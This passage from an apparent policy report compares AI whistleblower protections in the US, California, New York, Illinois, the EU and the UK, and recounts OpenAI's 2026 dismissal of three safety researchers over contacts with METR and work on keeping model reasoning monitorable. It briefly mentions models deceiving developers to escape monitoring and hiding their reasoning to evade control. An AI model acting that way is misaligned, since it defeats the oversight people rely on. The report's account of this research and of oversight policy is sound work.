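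However, the employee must report a *failure to respond* to a danger, so a company that had considered the danger and added some safeguard could argue that it had responded appropriately. But she needs only a reasonable belief that it hadn't. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they acted in good faith. The bill's text is slightly stricter, since an honest belief without a reasonable basis would not be enough.

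The evaluator with ten failed runs still can't show that the model is dangerous. But if her company publicly claimed to have "ruled out" the capability, she might report the claim as deceiving customers, which the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids.

She could take her report to a supervisor, anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes can investigate or act on it, a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects workers who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators.

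### How a claim would work

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

The bill takes its burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. As under SB 53, the worker must first show that her report contributed to the decision, and the employer must then meet a higher standard of proof.

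A case from January 2026 shows why the second step matters. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the bill had applied and her objections had qualified as reports of a danger, the timing would have helped her with the first step, and OpenAI would have had to prove its explanation to a high standard.

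Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing claims, but a dismissed evaluator who relied on that figure could lose her claim in the first few months. Under the bill, she must first complain to the Labor Department, following the airline law's procedure, which allows 90 days. The six-year limit applies only to lawsuits, alongside a shorter limit of three years from when the worker learns the facts.

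If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The doubling applies to pay, but much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in equity. She would have to recover lost equity as compensation or another "appropriate remedy".

No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration first. The bill also covers discrimination in "post-employment" terms, so a company that cancelled a former employee's equity because she had gone to Congress would probably break the law. The bill would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo much, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public.

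### From introduction to December 2026

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. House members soon introduced a companion bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. In June, 22 groups supported the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee on health, education, labour and pensions is responsible for it. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, the main reason for the bill is that severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from going to the government. In a statement that Senator Coons's office (2025) published, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed that employees have first-hand knowledge of dangerous practices.

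A year later the bill was still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also wrote that the amendment extended the protections to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covers them.

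In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if nobody objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or give a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it isn't clear whether Grassley's was one of them.

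Senator Rand Paul blocked a different bill that month, John Kennedy's proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said publicly that Congress should understand the technology better first, and warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Grassley's bill defines AI just as broadly, but it sets no requirements for how products are built, so Paul's argument is weaker against it.

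The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless Congress passes it, or attaches its protections to the defence bill, before the session ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control probably doesn't hurt its chances.

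### What supporters would change, and the case against

AIWI, the whistleblower group that compared the companies' policies, wants the bill to forbid employers from impeding reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. The current text makes a waiver unenforceable but doesn't expressly punish a company for writing one. AIWI's change could matter a great deal, because someone who signs a lifelong ban on criticism may obey it without asking a lawyer whether it is valid.

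AIWI would also let a court issue an injunction once there is reasonable cause to think retaliation has occurred. The airline procedure already offers some of the same protection by letting the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement, but a court might act sooner.

Its most contentious proposal is to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. A narrower version could protect disclosing that a test was inadequate, but not publishing logs that would help an attacker.

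The bill also offers no rewards, unlike the SEC's programme. A reward might persuade someone with millions of dollars in equity to risk reporting. But rewards usually come out of penalties, and with few federal rules on AI testing, there would often be no penalty.

AI companies' objection about trade secrets has some merit here, because the federal bill lacks SB 53's limits on how officials share a report. It would protect an employee who gave test logs to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the Constitution would shield that member from liability for reading them aloud in the chamber.

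A further objection is that managers might keep the most critical safety staff out of release meetings. Safety staff argue about danger all the time, and managers might exclude them if every such argument could later support a lawsuit. The words "substantial and specific" limit this risk, and federal agencies have worked under the same standard for decades. But the bill would apply it to every business that uses AI, including many with no lawyer who knows the standard. Congress could answer much of this objection by limiting the danger provision to developers of advanced models, although that would leave out workers at a hospital or bank who see a dangerous system in use.

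### What federal law already covers

Existing federal protection depends heavily on whether a safety problem is also a fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about what they reasonably believe is shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. American staff of Google DeepMind and Meta have this protection because their parent companies have long been public.

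The act protects a company's staff once the company has registered a class of shares for trading or must file regular reports with the SEC, as a listed company must. Anthropic publicly filed its registration documents on 26 October 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That filing does not bring its staff under the act, but the stock-market listing would. OpenAI's staff are not covered while their company remains private.

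The listing protects Anthropic's staff only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. An employee who says that a model is dangerous has not reported fraud, and Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning makes it hard to argue that the company hid the general danger, but it wouldn't excuse a specific false statement. If Anthropic told investors that testing had ruled out a capability, and an evaluator knew that the claim rested on ten runs, she could reasonably argue that the company had misled investors about something important to the business.

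The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies. It offers whistleblowers double back pay if they face retaliation, and rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected when a case brings more than $1 million in penalties. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it would not protect an OpenAI evaluator who told only her manager.

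If a company sells a model to the government and lies about its safety testing, an employee may be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered. Legal 500's example of fraud in the AI industry is "AI washing", in which a business exaggerates its use of AI. Inventing a safety test is different, but the same law could apply if the government paid for the model because of the test.

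Employees can also help the Federal Trade Commission, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The statute the commission enforces does not ban retaliation, so a company could punish an employee for volunteering test logs unless another law protected her, as Grassley's bill would.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The act protects them from liability under trade-secrets law for the disclosure, but it doesn't stop their employer from firing them. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

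### Whether Congress would displace state law

The whistleblower bill has no clause displacing state law, so workers in California could use it alongside SB 53. Separate bills on frontier AI do threaten SB 53.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills. The draft would block state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the block. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would supply the replacement rules, which would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents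 and accept independent review.

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would also have displaced SB 53. Critics said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider its risk thresholds.

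Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, California could probably keep any part of SB 53 that is stricter than the federal act.

Even if the federal act displaced state law broadly, SB 53's protection for employees might survive. The California legislature put that protection in the Labor Code and the rules for developers in the Business and Professions Code, and a federal law about building models might displace only the rules for developers. But if California law no longer required a developer to publish an honest account of its testing, an employee could no longer report a misleading system card as a breach of that law. She would have to argue instead that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

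The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's bill would work well together because the first would turn some poor safety practices into breaches of federal law and the second would protect the people who report them. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act and completely displaced the state laws, it could create new duties while weakening protection for the staff most likely to notice a breach.

#### New York and Illinois

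New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower chapter like SB 53's, so staff must rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors. It protects reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

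Illinois also protects some reports of dangers that break no law. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety, as well as reports of breaches of state and federal law. The Act could therefore protect an employee who reports a breach of the state's frontier act.

The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois apply to every industry, so a federal law about AI models would probably not override them. An evaluator in either state may have broader protection for reporting a danger than one in California, although California's SB 53 provides an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates.

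### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Workers would bring claims under the national law that implements the directive, so a worker in Paris would use the French law.

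The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

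This helps the evaluator more than any of the American laws. She could argue that ten attempts with one basic set of tools fall short of the state of the art, whatever the company claims in its system card. The company might answer that no rule sets a number of runs and that it had other evidence. But she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so she would not have to wait for the release.

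She could report through her company's internal channel, which the directive requires of most employers with at least 50 workers, or go straight to an authority. For these models, the obvious authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that lets people who work with a model developer report anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can ask them further questions through an encrypted inbox. The tool opened about eight months before the AI Act's link to the directive took effect, so people who used it before then had to rely on other laws for protection.

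European law also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker may go public if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, which normally means three months, or six in justified cases. She may also do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible; or
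- going to the authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

An evaluator who waited three months for an answer would often be too late to affect a release. The ten failures would not establish an imminent danger. But if the AI Office did nothing, she could eventually tell a newspaper about the ten runs, and the company could not enforce a confidentiality clause against her if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

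The directive also gives workers the most favourable burden of proof. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its action. National law must provide remedies, including temporary relief and full compensation, and no contract can waive these rights.

#### The code of practice

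Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include staff who feel able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Companies should tell workers about their whistleblower policy at least once a year. They should also not retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if she has reasonable grounds to believe it.

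The promise against retaliation covers information about *risks*, so it could help someone who can't identify a breach. But the company makes the promise to the Commission, and an employee couldn't ordinarily sue over it.

How much the system protects an evaluator depends on where she works. An evaluator in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but she would struggle to use European employment law against an American employer that dismissed her in California.

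### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law protects many people who evaluate its models. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally. The worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of these:

- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
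- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

Parliament has since added sexual harassment as a category. The health and safety category doesn't require a breach of law or a minimum number of victims, so Britain has protected some reports of dangers that break no law since 1999.

The danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals apply that reading to AI, it will exclude many catastrophic risks. An evaluator who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people has a very serious concern, but she doesn't think the deaths are likely. She might do better to report that the company is concealing a present danger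 or breaching a legal duty.

She can report to her employer or a lawyer under conditions that are easy to meet. She can also report to a "prescribed person", a recipient that ministers have listed for particular subjects. To do so, she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within those subjects and that her information is substantially true. The list is organised by sector and has no general AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from work activities, the Information Commissioner covers personal data, and members of the House of Commons can receive reports on any listed subject.

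As of 2025, ministers had not added the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, to the list of prescribed persons. A report to the institute would therefore normally have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to journalists. The worker must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Usually, she must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The act relaxes these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure.

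Companies can avoid this obstacle by authorising staff, in their own procedures, to report to an outside body. British law then treats the report as though the worker had made it to the employer. Google DeepMind could therefore give its staff a protected way to report to the institute, or to a private evaluator such as METR, by adding a sentence to its policy.

A British worker who is dismissed wins her claim only if the tribunal finds that her disclosure was the main reason, while in California it need only have contributed. In Britain, employees with short service usually have to prove the reason for dismissal themselves. For lesser harms, such as a lost promotion, the employer must show why it acted. Compensation is uncapped, and a dismissed worker has seven days to ask the tribunal to keep her contract in force until it decides the case. The act also voids any contract term that would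 stop her from making a protected disclosure.

### The four regimes side by side

| | California (SB 53) | Federal bill (not law) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person covered | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Current and former employees and contractors, at nearly any employer | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees, agency workers and many contractors |
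| Subject | Breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk | Security lapse, breach of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Crime, breach of legal duty, danger to health or safety, and other listed matters |
| Recipient | Manager, covered colleague with authority, attorney general or federal authority | Manager, colleague with authority, regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Employer, national authority or AI Office; the public under conditions | Employer, lawyer or prescribed person; others under stricter conditions |
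| Burden of proof | Worker shows the report contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Same as California | Worker shows a report and harm; employer must justify its action | Dismissal: disclosure must be the main reason. Other harm: employer must explain its action |
| Remedy | Temporary court order and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs | Temporary relief and full compensation under national law | Uncapped compensation, possible reinstatement and temporary continuation of contract |

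## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext and that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Much of the dispute is about contacts with private safety organisations. Neither SB 53 nor California's older whistleblower statute protects disclosures to such organisations.

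### Monitorability and the work with METR

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, which Wang co-authored. They argued that this reasoning offered a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, syndicated in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

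In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to use them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

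Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

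Greenblatt was therefore both an authorised investigator of the attack and a campaigner against designs that OpenAI might want to use. An employee could easily have had permission to discuss one subject with him but not the other.

Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the three researchers' later letter, and had signed the July open letter that used it.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that a new technique made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of internal design details, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and opened an investigation within weeks.

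Later that month, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The security officers found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

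Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI could probably defend its request if it had good grounds for suspecting the three researchers, but it has not publicly stated its grounds.

### The letter and OpenAI's statement

In its first statement, OpenAI did not name the researchers but said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted by thezvi). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

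The three wrote to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They made the letter public on 8 October. It is on Balesni's website, which CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to.

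In the letter, they denied being The Information's source and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to preserve monitorability and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside colleagues. They also asked for clear rules on working with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

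OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They agreed with the letter on monitorability, and said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details of the breach, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

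### The two accounts

OpenAI says all three researchers broke its policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The researchers say they heard different reasons when OpenAI dismissed them.

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has added |
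|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" and disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, and used disappearing messages | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | The same reply about Signal |
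| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | The access itself was not the problem |

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly said that it found the source of the article.

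Nobody has published the policies the three allegedly broke, the information they allegedly mishandled, or the investigation's findings. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing when it dismissed him.

The two accounts of Korbak's case could both be partly true. He could have had full authority to talk to METR and still have sent Greenblatt something he shouldn't have. All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The best evidence would be their messages, but Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones, so some of that evidence may no longer exist.

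OpenAI's position on Wang is harder to follow. She says it dismissed her for accessing the executive's email, but it later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access. It may have objected to what she did with an email, or to something she has not mentioned. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Opening one email by accident and reporting it would seem to be such a mistake, so OpenAI would need to show something worse to justify dismissing her.

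### Whether the law protected them

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53 because both worked on AI safety and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. The act's definition of a critical safety incident also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, the kind of behaviour their research aimed to catch. Wang also worked on safety or alignment, but published accounts give less detail about her duties. Section 1102.5, the older statute, doesn't require a safety role.

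The researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt do not qualify as protected disclosures because of who received the information. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan reports that Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. OpenAI's permission would not make these conversations protected. It would help to show that a researcher had followed the company's rules, but a Californian employer can usually dismiss someone who has broken no rule.

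The researchers would do better to rely on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak says he spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Both statutes can protect reports made to board members and senior executives.

They would still have to show that the law covers the kind of problem they reported. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law, and press accounts of the letter and the researchers' posts mention no accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. Under SB 53, reporting a specific and substantial danger could be enough. An employee might do that by warning that a particular model was hiding its reasoning and could escape control with catastrophic results. A proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs looks more like an argument about research policy.

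In court, each researcher would have to prove that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. It would have to produce much of what it has kept private, including the rule, the information and probably its treatment of other staff who broke the same rule. But if the court decided that none of the reports was protected, the whistleblower claims would fail before OpenAI had to justify the dismissals.

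Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes they may go to the government. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week of the dismissals in an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, and Korbak would have been a useful witness. There is no published evidence that OpenAI feared he would talk to the state, and dismissing him would have been a poor way to stop him, since he can still do so.

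No court has ruled on the dismissals. No lawsuit or formal complaint by the three researchers had become public by early December, though a report to the attorney general under SB 53 could stay confidential.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it a firing offence, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply has become public. The twenty members cannot compel OpenAI to answer, but House committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control those committees from January 2027.

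### What OpenAI has a right to protect

OpenAI has a good commercial reason to guard its model designs, because a rival that learned how Astra worked could skip much of the research. It also had recent cause to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If a technique makes models more capable but harder to monitor, leaking the details could help other companies copy it. Several outside experts had said they worried more about such copying than about Astra itself. Someone who leaked the design to raise the alarm might therefore speed up the race that Korbak and Balesni wanted to prevent.

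Other companies set similar limits on what staff can share. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access close to an employee's, it told its own staff to share information with them, except for categories it considered at high risk of leaking, such as model architectures. OpenAI was also facing several investigations after the summer's incidents and needed to keep its records, so it could reasonably object if staff discussed an incident in disappearing messages.

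These reasons justify protecting a design's details much better than they justify restricting discussion of its effects. OpenAI itself disclosed in its system card that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, without explaining how to build the model. But an employee who wants to argue that a particular design will make monitoring worse may have to describe the design. Balesni's solution was to remove the sensitive details first, according to the letter quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but he and the company might disagree about which details were sensitive.

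### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on that team, was dismissed with him. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was not clear what information they had allegedly leaked.

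Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believed OpenAI had other reasons for dismissing him, namely a memo he had written about its security and his refusal to sign the staff letter that demanded the board's resignation after it removed Altman in November 2023. About 95% of staff signed that letter, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, so his refusal would have stood out. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI had not responded to Aschenbrenner's account more than a week after he gave it.

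In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

In her case, the dissent and the alleged misconduct were separate acts. A court could decide whether the discrimination happened by hearing from the colleague and other witnesses, without learning how OpenAI builds its models. It could then ask whether the company would have dismissed her for that discrimination if she had supported the product.

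### Why motive is hard to prove

The misconduct alleged against Korbak and Balesni was largely the same activity as their safety work. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and OpenAI says in effect that he did it improperly. If an executive had written in an email that Korbak talked to METR too much, the email could be read as evidence of retaliation or as a legitimate worry about leaks.

The fact that the people OpenAI dismissed were prominent critics also proves little. An honest investigator looking for the source of a story about Astra's design would start with staff who knew about the design, disliked its effect on monitorability and talked to outside researchers, and an executive who wanted to get rid of critics would choose much the same people. Wang's case fits this explanation less well, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with Greenblatt. Investigators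 who search widely for one leak may discover a separate offence, but they may also be looking for any offence that would justify dismissing someone.

OpenAI can point out that it had previously tolerated the researchers' public criticism. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. While still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The company had also endorsed the letter on pacing that Wang signed. This evidence does not settle why they were dismissed, because a company can tolerate general warnings about AI and still resent an employee who helps outsiders examine a particular failure.

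The best evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers would be a comparison with how it treated other staff. If OpenAI had also dismissed people who used Signal to discuss ordinary commercial matters with outsiders, its explanation would be much more convincing. If many employees did this and only safety researchers lost their jobs, a court could infer that the rule was an excuse. The dismissed researchers don't have the records needed to make this comparison, which OpenAI holds.

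Secrecy makes it hard for either side to persuade the public. OpenAI cannot describe a leaked design without leaking more of it, and a researcher cannot quote a confidential message to prove that it was harmless. thezvi accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to reveal them. He also points out that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. That gives a company a reason to be vague whether its case is strong or weak. A court might learn far more than the press has, partly because a judge in a lawsuit could examine the evidence under seal.

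Several former employees saw a pattern in these cases. One of them, Girish Sastry, wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and waits for people to forget. Repeated disputes justify some suspicion, but OpenAI has thousands of staff, and a few contested dismissals in two and a half years would not be unusual for a company that size. It would be stronger evidence of a pattern if safety staff who criticised the company lost their jobs more often than comparable colleagues who didn't, but nobody has published those figures.

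The dismissals may also have been an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him wished the explanation were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Such a mistake would be unfair to the three researchers, but it would not be retaliation, and whistleblower law would give them no remedy.

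### Evidence of a chilling effect

The dismissals may have discouraged other staff from speaking, whatever OpenAI's motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. The three had made a similar point in their letter, and Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

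This evidence comes almost entirely from people with a grievance against OpenAI. They are well placed to hear from friends at the company, but nobody has published a survey of staff or figures on how many concerns employees raised before and after 1 October. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the case. They may have stayed silent because they were frightened, because they didn't want to discuss their colleagues' dismissals in public, or because they thought the company was right.

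In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. But the sources spoke anonymously, and some worked for neither company.

The dismissals can have a chilling effect even if OpenAI had no retaliatory motive. Staff cannot see the evidence against the three either, so they must guess which contacts are safe, and a cautious person will avoid some that OpenAI would have allowed. The company could reduce this harm without discussing the dismissals by granting the letter's request for clear rules. It could say which subjects staff may discuss with which organisations, which messaging apps they may use, and who can approve an exception. A strict rule would probably do less damage than an unclear one, because staff would know what they could still say.

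The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Wang still worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

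## Outside evaluators and advisers who can receive concerns

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked the company for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. A company can partly meet that request by admitting an embedded evaluator, because it must then decide in advance what staff may tell that person. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, but Anthropic's version would be much more useful to an employee with doubts about a release.

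### The September pledges

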